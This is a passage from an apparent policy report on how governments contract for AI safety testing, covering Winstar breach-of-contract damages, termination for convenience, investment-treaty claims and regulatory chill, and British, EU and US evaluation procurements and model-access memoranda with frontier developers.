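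Souter also acknowledged the worry about regulatory chill, writing that agreements of this kind "may indirectly deter needed governmental regulation by raising its costs". He answered that all regulation has costs, and that a government free to break its promises would pay more for every later contract. Winstar is weak evidence of chill, because Congress knew that the bill would break the agreements and passed it anyway. But it may have done so because it didn't expect to pay. One supporter, Representative Rostenkowski, said that the agreements were "not contracts written in stone".

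### What the thrifts recovered

The ruling held the government liable and left damages to later trials. Thrifts and their investors filed more than 120 cases and claimed around $30 billion. They recovered far less, mainly because judges were sceptical of claims for profits the thrifts would have made under the old rules.

Of the plaintiffs in the well-known cases, Glendale did best. The trial court first awarded it $909 million, largely on the theory that the government should return the value of the benefit it had received. According to FindLaw, the appeal court rejected the idea that Glendale had conferred such a large benefit and told the trial court to calculate reliance damages instead, which repay losses a party suffers by trusting a promise. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the new award was $381 million and that the appeal court upheld it in 2004.

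Others got much less. California Federal received $23 million for the cost of replacing its lost regulatory capital, but nothing for lost profits after a six-week trial on them, according to the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for these claims. The owners of Bank United sought as much as $560 million in lost profits, and the trial court awarded $8.8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Bank United v. United States*. According to the Federal Circuit, Westfed won about $305 million at trial, but the court rejected its claim for more than $800 million in unpaid obligations to its investors, and both sides appealed. Several thrifts recovered nothing. The last case ended in December 2015, 26 years after the statute.

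An evaluator in the same position could expect a court to give real weight to the cost of a purpose-built laboratory, but much less to the contracts the evaluator had hoped to win later.

The agency that makes a promise may not be the one that pays for breaking it. The US Treasury's standing Judgment Fund pays court awards that no other money covers. It paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, roughly half of it for breach of contract, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund*. Agencies have to reimburse the fund for ordinary procurement disputes. When an agency doesn't have to reimburse it, the damages can't do much to discourage the agency's officials from making a rash promise or breaking it.

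### Ending a contract without breaking it

Most American government purchases never raise these questions, because the government can terminate the contract "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the supplier or any special reason. The standard federal clause is so well established that, in G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States (1963), a court read it into an Army housing contract that omitted it. A contractor can challenge a termination only in narrow circumstances, such as bad faith.

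When the government terminates a fixed-price contract, it normally pays for the work done so far, a reasonable profit on that work and the cost of winding up, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. Suppose an evaluator agrees to a price of $54 million for work that will cost it $50 million, a profit of 8% on cost. The government terminates the contract when the evaluator has spent $20 million, and winding up costs another $1 million. The evaluator is entitled to $20 million for the work, $1.6 million in profit and $1 million for winding up, a total of $22.6 million, minus whatever the government has already paid.

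If the government had broken the contract instead, the evaluator could have claimed its lost profit on the remaining $30 million of work, another $2.4 million. The clause saves the government that profit, which is small relative to the price because testing is labour-intensive and most of the price is cost that the evaluator avoids once it stops. The saving is larger when the supplier's margin is high. If the contract guarantees payment for unused capacity, that guarantee may cost far more than either figure.

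British law has no comparable general right. A department that wants to end a contract early when the supplier isn't at fault needs a clause allowing it, though the government's model contract for services includes one. The Procurement Act 2023 adds an implied right to terminate in certain situations, such as when a supplier becomes liable to exclusion from public contracts, but a change of policy isn't one of them.

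### Changing a contract under EU law

A public buyer in the EU that would rather adapt a contract than end it also generally needs a new tender for any substantial change, because other companies might have bid for the new version. Article 72 of the 2014 procurement directive allows several exceptions, including changes that the original contract clearly provided for and small changes, which for services means less than 10% of the original price and below the threshold for EU-wide tenders. It also allows changes made necessary by circumstances that a diligent buyer couldn't have foreseen, provided that they add no more than 50% to the price and don't alter the overall nature of the contract.

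The Commission's own purchases, including the AI Office's tender, come under a separate financial regulation with similar limits. The exception for small changes would let an average lot in that tender grow by a little under €150,000. The exception for unforeseen circumstances may not help much either, because drafts of EU legislation are public for years. A new law that required different tests could therefore force the AI Office to hold another tender, which takes months. That would delay the testing but shouldn't delay the law, unless legislators are unwilling to pass a rule before anyone can check compliance with it.

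A contractor whose work becomes more expensive can claim compensation if its contract, or the national law that governs it, makes the public authority bear that risk. French law, for example, compensates a contractor when the authority that signed the contract uses its other powers in a way that raises the contractor's costs, but usually not when parliament passes a general law. A developer without a contract has a much weaker claim. To recover from the EU, it has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it. In FIAMM (2008), the Court of Justice held that EU law provides no compensation for harm caused by lawful legislation.

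### Investment treaties and promises of stability

Foreign investors can sometimes bypass national courts. In an investment treaty, each state promises to treat investors from the other fairly and to compensate them if it expropriates their investments. An investor can take a dispute to a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, which can award damages but can't repeal a law.

The Swedish energy company Vattenfall has used this route against Germany twice. In 2009 it claimed about €1.4 billion over environmental conditions that Hamburg had attached to a coal plant's water permit. The two sides settled, and the plant got looser conditions. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that Germany had broken nature protection law when it authorised the plant. The settlement is about as close to documented regulatory chill as a case gets, because a regulator weakened a specific requirement to end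 a specific claim.

The second case suggests the opposite. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion in arbitration. The closures went ahead, but in 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies a total of €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received about €1.43 billion of this and dropped its claim. Much of the pressure to pay came from Germany's Constitutional Court, which had ruled that the companies deserved compensation for some of their losses. German companies that couldn't use the treaty were also paid, so it is hard to say how much difference the arbitration made.

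Spain attracted investment in wind and solar power with generous guaranteed tariffs, then cut them in stages between 2010 and 2014. Investors brought about 50 claims, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty, and tribunals have awarded them well over €1 billion. NextEra, an American company, won about €291 million in 2019. Eiser won €128 million in 2017, but a review committee annulled the award three years later because an arbitrator hadn't disclosed his ties to an expert witness. Spain kept its reforms and resisted payment, so investors can wait a long time for their money even after they win. In 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid.

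The tribunals disagreed about how much stability Spain had promised. In Charanne v. Spain (2016), which concerned only the early cuts, the tribunal held that investors can't expect rules to stay the same without a specific commitment. Later tribunals found that, even without one, the full set of changes breached Spain's obligations to investors.

A stabilisation clause, often found in mining and oil contracts, is a specific commitment of this kind. In the strictest form, the law in force at signing governs the project for its whole life. More often, the state can change the law but must then restore the investor's financial position. This second form resembles Souter's reading of the thrift agreements. In Parkerings v. Lithuania (2007), a tribunal treated such a clause as an exception to a state's ordinary freedom to change its laws.

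Investment-treaty claims look hard to bring over AI evaluation contracts. A short contract to run tests may not count as an investment, although a data centre built for a government probably would. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States has no treaty with the UK, France or Germany that would let them bring such claims. A company could route its investment through a subsidiary in another country, but when Philip Morris tried this to challenge Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes, the tribunal rejected its claim in 2015 as an abuse of process.

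### Studies of regulatory chill

Researchers have looked for regulatory chill mostly under investment treaties, where claims are large and public. Case studies have found more of it than other kinds of research. The political scientist Kyla Tienhaara examined Indonesia, which banned open-pit mining in protected forests in 1999 and later exempted 13 companies after some had threatened arbitration. But Indonesia also wanted the mining revenue and might have granted the exemptions without any threat.

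New Zealand offers clearer evidence because its government said why it was waiting. In 2013 it announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, but only after seeing the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Parliament passed the law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost its challenge. The threat of a claim delayed the rule by perhaps three years but didn't stop it.

Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott tried to observe the earlier stage, when officials drop an idea before anyone outside government hears of it. They interviewed about 50 people with experience of government in Ontario and reported that ministries had changed how they vet proposals to account for trade and investment law. Interviews can uncover cases that leave no public record, but officials may exaggerate a legal risk to explain a decision they made for other reasons, and the legal advice is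 usually confidential.

Statistical studies of regulatory chill have reached different results. Christine Côté's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics (2014) found little sign of it in health, safety and environmental regulation. Carolina Moehlecke (2020) studied anti-smoking policies across countries and found that governments became more hesitant about the particular measures that tobacco companies were challenging elsewhere. These results may be compatible, because a count of all regulation would easily miss an effect confined to one or two measures.

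All of this work is limited because nobody has a list of the rules that governments would otherwise have passed. Studies that start from known threats overestimate regulatory chill, because some of the threatened rules would have failed anyway, while studies that start from published drafts underestimate it. There is also a dispute about what should count as chill, since a treaty is working as intended when legal vetting removes a clause that discriminates against foreign companies.

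The studies that find regulatory chill are the better guide to what can happen, but they concern claims that were very large compared with evaluation contracts. New Zealand was watching a dispute with a multinational company over a policy that threatened the company's brands. A department that owes an evaluator a few million pounds has much less reason to hesitate to regulate.

### Two contracts for AI testing

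Suppose a ministry hires an evaluator on an ordinary three-year contract that it can terminate on notice. After a year, the legislature gives the work to a public inspectorate. Nothing in British, American or EU law would let the evaluator block that decision, and the ministry would owe whatever the termination clause provides. Souter's example of a contract that limits no sovereign power was the purchase of food for an army, and a contract for ordinary testing is close to that. A smaller dispute could arise if the new law changed the tests while the contract continued. In one American case that Souter cites, a court made the government pay a contractor's costs of complying with new safety regulations because the contract had incorporated the old ones.

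Suppose a developer offers the ministry £100 million in model credits, and in return the ministry agrees that the developer won't face mandatory testing for five years. This looks more like the thrift mergers, where regulators short of cash offered favourable rules instead, than like buying tests.

In Britain the developer would have trouble enforcing the promise. Parliament could legislate regardless, and a court would probably treat a minister's promise not to use regulatory powers as an unlawful fetter on those powers. A vaguer promise to seek helpful legislation might not be a contract at all. In *The Quebec Skating Club v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1893), the Exchequer Court of Canada held that the Crown owed no damages for breaking a government pledge to promote legislation.

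In the United States the developer would have a better chance, provided it asked for money and could show that the agency had accepted the risk of a change in the law and had the authority to do so. The thrift regulators had a statute that let them guarantee buyers against loss. CAISI's standing was much less secure in May 2026, and its power to run voluntary tests on models doesn't obviously include the power to insure developers against Congress. Even if the developer won, the Winstar awards suggest that it would recover the cost of the credits more easily than the profits it had expected from five years without mandatory tests.

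## What governments have paid for: evaluation and compute contracts

The testing contracts that governments have made public look like ordinary service purchases. Most are small and short, and the suppliers are mainly research organisations and consultancies. The details come from procurement notices, which public buyers publish when they plan a purchase or award a contract. AISI's notices go back to December 2023.

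### What AISI has bought

In January 2025 AISI considered bringing its outside work under one framework agreement. *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a notice from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), valued the agreement at £19.5 million over three years. The notice listed nine areas of work, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, autonomous systems and the supply of people for studies. DSIT expected to publish a tender notice on 1 May 2025 but did not commit to going ahead.

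The planned framework apparently didn't go ahead, as no tender or award notice for it seems to exist. AISI mostly bought through a dynamic purchasing system instead, which is a list of approved suppliers that new companies can join at any time. The department either holds a small competition among these suppliers or buys from one directly. In the summer of 2025, DSIT used this system to award two contracts covering three of the nine areas. Together they are worth £10 million, just over half the value of the planned framework, so AISI may have decided that it didn't need the framework.

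The first of the two contracts is in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). DSIT estimated the work at £2.5 million, then awarded £5 million to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research nonprofit, without explaining the difference. The second contract, published on Find a Tender, went to Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. AISI wanted participants for about 20 "uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people do a task, and for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects its users. It expected an uplift study to need about 200 people for four hours each.

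Three earlier contracts date from the winter of 2024–25. DSIT (2025) paid Smarter Society to run a fund that would "massively increase the number of evaluations" available to AISI, but did not name who built them. In another notice, DSIT (2025) describes the consultancy Capgemini as a "Strategic Business Partner" that would help AISI work with outside evaluation developers. Faculty, a London AI company, worked on how attackers might get around a model's safeguards, according to DSIT (2024).

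AISI's other purchases are mostly smaller. The earliest was 25 days of work from a company called Advai, recorded in *AI Safety Institute* (2023), which BEIS, DSIT's predecessor, appears to have published. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) covers attempts by specialists to make a model misbehave. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids to help test what models know about chemistry and biology. SaferAI, a French organisation, won the contract to review AISI's own risk assessment methods (DSIT, 2025). In 2026, DSIT hired RAND Europe to work out how to monitor AI risks to national infrastructure (DSIT, 2026).

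| Supplier | Work | Value | Term | How DSIT chose | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Evaluation and computing capacity | £30,000 | 5–30 December 2023 | Order under a cloud framework | BEIS, December 2023 |
| Turing Innovations | Red teaming with human experts | £160,750 | Signed March 2024, no end date given | Direct award | DSIT, April 2024 |
| Open for bids | Chemistry and biology evaluations | £950,000 (estimate) | 12 months, plus 6 if both sides agree | Open tender | DSIT, August 2024 |
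| Smarter Society | Fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million | 21 October 2024 – 31 March 2025 | Purchasing system | DSIT, October 2025 |
| Faculty | Threats to model safeguards | £298,630 | 11 November 2024 – 31 March 2025 | Purchasing system | DSIT, November 2024 |
| Capgemini | Partner for evaluation work | £1.875 million | 19 December 2024 – 31 March 2025 | Purchasing system | DSIT, January 2025 |
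| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5 million | Signed July 2025, no end date given | Purchasing system, 18 bids | DSIT, July 2025 |
| Prolific | Study participants and platform | £5 million | Signed August 2025, no end date given | Purchasing system, 2 bids | Find a Tender, September 2025 |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's methods | £63,543 | Signed October 2025, no end date given | Direct award | DSIT, October 2025 |
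| RAND Europe | Infrastructure risk monitoring | £348,959 | 5 January – 6 July 2026 | Purchasing system | DSIT, January 2026 |

### Do short terms keep the government free?

All three contracts from the winter of 2024–25 ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British government's financial year. They lasted between about three and a half and five and a half months and were worth about £4.5 million together. They created almost no legal lock-in. Even if a new law had made them pointless on 1 January 2025 and DSIT had still had to pay every supplier in full, the contracts would have ended within three months, which is less time than most bills take to get through Parliament.

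Departments usually can't carry unspent money into the next financial year, so they have a strong reason to finish a purchase by the end of March. The contract dates probably have little to do with keeping options for regulation open. The government's liability is small either way. But a supplier with a four-month contract has little reason to build anything that only AISI would use, such as a secure laboratory, for the reasons Williamson gives.

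One winter is too little to generalise from, though. RAND Europe's contract ran past the end of the financial year. The chemistry and biology tender offered a full year, with an extension only if both the buyer and the supplier agreed. DSIT gave no end date for its two largest contracts. The most it could lose on them is probably close to their combined value of £10 million, and that amount falls as the suppliers do the work.

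The clearest exception to the short terms is a contract outside AISI. In January 2026 DSIT signed a four-year, £10.5 million agreement with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to set up a centre that develops new ways to test AI systems. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) shows that it chose the laboratory without a competition, on the ground that no other supplier could do the work. The performance targets show how hard it is to write quality into a contract. The laboratory has to produce at least three research outputs a year and take part in at least three events, whatever their quality. A law that required more testing would increase demand for good measurement, so this contract is unlikely to discourage anyone from passing one.

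### Do repeat purchases suggest dependence?

AISI has bought some kinds of work several times. Stotles, a procurement data company, lists two awards from about January 2024: £289,800 for biology benchmarks and £220,000 for a platform and participants for an uplift study. Prolific's later contract, which also covers other studies, is more than 20 times as large as the uplift study award. Two more chemistry and biology awards followed, in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* in mid-2024 and in DESNZ's *AISI ChemBio* in February 2025. DESNZ, the energy department, shares a purchasing team with DSIT. Find a Tender also records a £235,084 purchase of biology evaluations, carried out in the United States.

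A government that repeatedly needs evaluations can use different suppliers. No supplier appears twice among the evaluation awards that identify one. Competition was also strong for the cyber and autonomy contract, which drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized companies. If Rethink Priorities closed, AISI would have other potential suppliers to approach.

Few organisations can write and grade chemistry and biology tests, so one would most expect AISI to return to the same supplier for these. That is harder to judge than in other areas, because the available records of the repeat purchases don't name the winning suppliers.

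DSIT has openly relied on existing suppliers for work other than testing. In June 2026 it gave Avella Security a short contract to continue security and programme support inside AISI, citing the need for "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). It also directly awarded £720,000 to Mila, a Canadian research institute, for work on the International AI Safety Report, according to a notice on Find a Tender. DSIT's reasons included the lack of another supplier and that it was buying repeat services. These awards suggest that DSIT sometimes finds it hard to change suppliers, but nothing links either award to a decision about regulation.

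AISI's outside spending is also small compared with its funding of £66 million a year. Its awards with a published value total about £16 million since December 2023. A DSIT notice records one of these awards, £440,000 for cyber and safeguard tests by the security company Gray Swan. AISI also gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000 through its Challenge Fund, according to DSIT (2025). AISI therefore appears to use contractors to supplement its own staff.

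### The AI Office's six lots

The European Commission can compel a developer to let it evaluate a model, but it needs tests to run. Its €9.08 million tender pays for them. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the value of each lot:

| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
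| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The contractors help set risk thresholds, build new tests, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and a reporting template. When the office evaluates a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can run these tests, partly with the software from the sixth lot, and order extra work such as an uplift study. It then compares the results with the thresholds, which are the Commission's only agreed way to tell whether a score is alarming. If a model is too dangerous, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model.

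The new tests, which stay private to the European Commission, could reduce its dependence on its contractors if it can keep and run them after the contracts end. But SecureBio will contribute an existing test, its own Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's scheme, and it has not announced the terms on which the Commission could use that test with another supplier. SecureBio will also measure how human experts perform, so that the Commission can compare models' scores with theirs. A new contractor would need time to reproduce that work.

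FAR.AI leads the first lot, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. Its subcontractors are GovAI and two specialist companies, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The work lasts three years, so the six organisations share about €600,000 a year. SaferAI has also reviewed AISI's methods, so it, like SecureBio, has worked for two of the three testing bodies.

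Paperwork may shrink the pool further. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained that AI tenders usually go to "the same standard consultants" because they know the procedures. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner. He was promoting free help from his company, but his advice fits the result of the first lot, where several specialist groups bid together.

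Even if an organisation has won the tender, the Commission must check its ties with developers before appointing it as an outside expert, to make sure it is independent enough to evaluate a particular developer's model. An evaluator that also tests models for developers might be able to build the Commission's tools but be unsuitable for a particular case. The Commission would then need its own staff or another expert to run the tests.

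### CAISI's orders as needed

The American arrangement commits the government to even less. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) sought suppliers to work "on an as needed basis". NIST planned to sign basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for future orders. Under *Basic ordering agreements* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), such an agreement is not a contract and must not imply that the government will place an order. Officials also have to seek competition for each order, so a company with an agreement can't assume it will get any work.

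In August 2025 NIST signed agreements with the research institute Battelle, the consultancy Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements were capped at $3 million, which the five appear to share. They ran for one year, and the government could extend them up to four times, by a year each time. By December, SecureBio had received one order, worth $331,800, according to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. The government could have let SecureBio's agreement lapse in August 2026 without owing it anything beyond its existing orders.

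NIST instead bought tests of models' hacking abilities through a one-year order with a company called Analygence, placed under an existing contract, according to HigherGov (2025), another procurement database. Analygence competed against one other bidder and charges by the hour. The order could reach $2.1 million, but NIST had set aside only about $814,000 when HigherGov recorded it. Paying by the hour and releasing money in stages both make it cheaper for NIST to end the work early.

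Governments can drop these arrangements too easily. NIST needed approval under President Trump's cost-cutting programme before it could sign the biology agreements, and it warned bidders that it might cancel the purchase without paying their costs. A supplier facing that risk will be reluctant to hire staff or invest in advance. If Congress later required testing, CAISI would be free to redesign its purchases, but it might have few suppliers ready to expand.

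### Commitments to buy computing power

Commitments to buy computing power are much larger. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers access to public supercomputers, and DSIT plans to add capacity from commercial cloud providers. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) estimates the cost at £250 million including tax, more than ten times the value of all AISI's known evaluation awards. DSIT planned to hire one company to manage the service from June 2026 to March 2029, with a possible extra year. The company would buy computing from several cloud providers and could also supply its own.

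An earlier notice on Find a Tender described "a core reserved capacity, with the option to scale up". Customers usually pay for reserved computing whether or not they use it, so this may be the closest a British notice for AI computing comes to a take-or-pay term. The 2026 notice dropped the phrase and stressed flexibility, so the final contract may not guarantee much.

Even a large guarantee here would probably do little to prevent a stricter law on frontier models, because researchers could use the same computers for other work, and a new inspectorate could use them too. The guarantee would matter more if the government wanted to stop renting computers and build its own. Some cloud providers, such as Google, also train frontier models, so some of the money could reach a frontier developer, though as payment for computing power rather than for safety evaluation.

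Britain has also promised to buy computer chips that companies are still developing. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £150 million, up from an original £100 million, for new inference chips, which run AI models after training. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that ministers modelled this advance purchase commitment on the government's Covid-19 vaccine purchases. Liz Kendall, the science secretary, offered British start-ups guaranteed payments for chips that meet set performance standards. DSIT planned to award the money in the summer of 2026, but no award notice seems to have followed by early October.

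The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* presents the commitment as support for British chip designers. A law on testing AI models wouldn't make the chips useless, so the commitment gives the government little reason to avoid one. A law about the chips themselves could cause more difficulty. If Parliament required AI chips to include a security feature that the agreed standard omitted, the government might have to pay the supplier to redesign them, or accept chips that no longer met its own rules. It could avoid most of this problem by including in the contract a right to update the standard.

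### No known guarantee for safety evaluation by developers

No government is publicly known to have guaranteed a payment to a frontier developer for safety evaluation. The suppliers named in procurement notices for evaluation are testing organisations, consultancies and recruiters of study participants, and none is a frontier developer. None of the notices mentions a guaranteed minimum payment to an outside evaluator, and US rules do not allow one in CAISI's basic ordering agreements.

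Governments mainly need access to models, and developers already give them that under agreements for which NIST announced no fee. Developers also test their models before release for their own reasons, so a government that paid for those tests might get little that it wouldn't have got anyway, and it would still have to check the results independently.

The public record is incomplete, so a guarantee could exist without appearing in it. Notices usually leave out the terms that matter most to a later legislature, such as what the government owes if it ends the contract early and who pays when the law changes. DSIT published the contracts with Advai and Gray Swan in redacted form. Governments can also keep some defence and intelligence contracts secret, and AI testing overlaps with both fields.

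Even the published information can be hard to find or interpret. DSIT announced the £2.3 million contract with Smarter Society almost a year after awarding it, and six months after the work was due to end. Prolific's notice is titled "5000000", so a search for AISI's name in titles would miss it. DSIT published two notices for Faculty's contract on the same day, which could be mistaken for two contracts because their maximum values differ. One gave £600,000, and the other, DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), gave £900,000.

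These gaps make it quite possible that a small guarantee exists somewhere. A guarantee large enough to discourage legislation would be harder to hide, because auditors and legislators can examine the budget that would fund it and a developer would have reason to mention it to investors. For AISI's ordinary contracts, the main gap is the termination terms. Many probably include the early termination right in the government's model contract, but confirming this would require seeing the contracts. A freedom of information request for the two £5 million contracts would be a good place to start.

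## Agreements with frontier developers for access, credits and testing

Governments get access to unreleased models through documents much looser than their procurement contracts. Most of these documents are memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do but which courts don't normally enforce, and some are barely a page long.

### What the American agreements cover

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The texts don't seem to be public. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets out how the institute will receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and the developers would also research ways to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and the institute planned to work with its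 British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers. NIST didn't define a major model or mention a minimum period for testing, so a developer could hand over a model two days before launch and still meet the terms as NIST summarized them. NIST also didn't say who decides whether to publish the results. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

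Under the agreements of May 2026, CAISI can evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release and research their capabilities and security risks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft, which gave the most detail, will develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists and has a similar agreement with Britain's AISI.

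By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It is unclear which terms changed. But the renegotiation is evidence that these agreements do little to bind a government. A new administration renegotiated its predecessor's agreements in less than two years, and nobody reported that it had to pay compensation or ask Congress.

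The agreements now operate alongside a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration introduced to support an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The administration had not published the framework by 9 September, when advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. The signatories came from both the left and the right, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Nothing suggests that the framework includes a promise of lighter regulation for developers later, but outsiders can't rule that out while it stays secret.

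### The British memoranda

DSIT signed voluntary, legally non-binding memoranda with three developers in 2025. The memoranda differ in how much they offer AISI.

The first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), continues a research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems but doesn't mention access to any model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer, since the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It doesn't define priority, which could mean access before the public, before other governments, or both.

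| Agreement | Models and timing | Sharing and publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Institute gives feedback to developers; no known rule on publishing results | Not public |
| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models before release | Shared datasets with Microsoft; no known rule on publishing results | Not public |
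| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | None named | Research collaboration continues | No end date |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | None named | Possible programme for sharing technical information | No end date |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Frontier models, with "priority" but no timing | More exchange of technical information; privacy law covers shared data | 36 months |

These documents probably aren't the whole arrangement. Each allows for separate binding agreements, and developers are unlikely to give AISI their unreleased models without a confidentiality contract. AISI also has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which provides for shared data and ideas and for joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. One of the first topics is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through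 a problem. This research is valuable, but it also makes AISI a co-author with a company whose models it tests.

The memoranda mostly cover work other than safety. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and Google DeepMind will try to build a version of Gemini around England's national curriculum. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for new data centres, and may help apply AI in justice and defence. Anthropic is working on how citizens find government information online. A minister who clashed with one of these companies over regulation would therefore risk the company's other work with the government as well as AISI's access.

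Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* says that OpenAI's memorandum is not binding and that the government could still buy from Anthropic. It adds that regulators might be more inclined to favour OpenAI if they came to depend on its tools. That second claim is speculation about products the government might adopt, but a department that ran its casework on one company's model would find it harder to give up that model than to leave a memorandum. The Google DeepMind agreement contains the most careful safeguard against favouritism. It creates no financial commitments, and signing it neither helps nor harms the company when it later competes for public contracts.

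### How AISI went without a model

Until September 2026, voluntary access had worked well for Britain. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Four days before that debate, the US government had shown how quickly it could cut off access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order came three days after the launch of Fable 5, over a disputed "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate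 AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. AISI did not get to test it first. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. That month it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

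AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

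AISI had regained at least some access by October, when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported that he didn't list the others, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Access to Gemini 4 Argon is only weak evidence that the White House had relaxed its position, because the reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

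### The company's choice and the government's request

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI by choice or at the US government's request. The company's launch announcement suggests a government request, since it described "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners in the United States and abroad. A senior American official also told Politico that testing in the United States first had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

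However, the White House made a request rather than an order, and nobody has reported when. AISI did test Astra before release in the same few weeks. The policy may only have set an order of testing, in which case American testers could have finished with Astra in time for AISI to start. The two companies may also have responded differently to the same request.

Anthropic had more reason than most developers to comply. It had lost the use of two models in June, and in March the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses, as Tom's Hardware reported. The record is thin, but my best reading is that Anthropic was complying with the request. The date of the request would resolve much of the uncertainty.

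What Britain could do depends on the cause. Parliament could require a reluctant developer to give access, and back the requirement with fines or a ban on sales. But a British law can't override a US government ban on sharing a model, and a developer subject to both might withdraw the model from Britain. A testing law also might not have covered Mythos 5.1. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to developers that put a model on the European market, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. A legal power like Article 92 would therefore do more to reduce dependence on developers than dependence on the United States.

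An agreement between the two governments might help more, but the existing one is too general. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain promises to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including work to better understand the most advanced models. It doesn't specify who tests a model first or whether the Americans will share their results.

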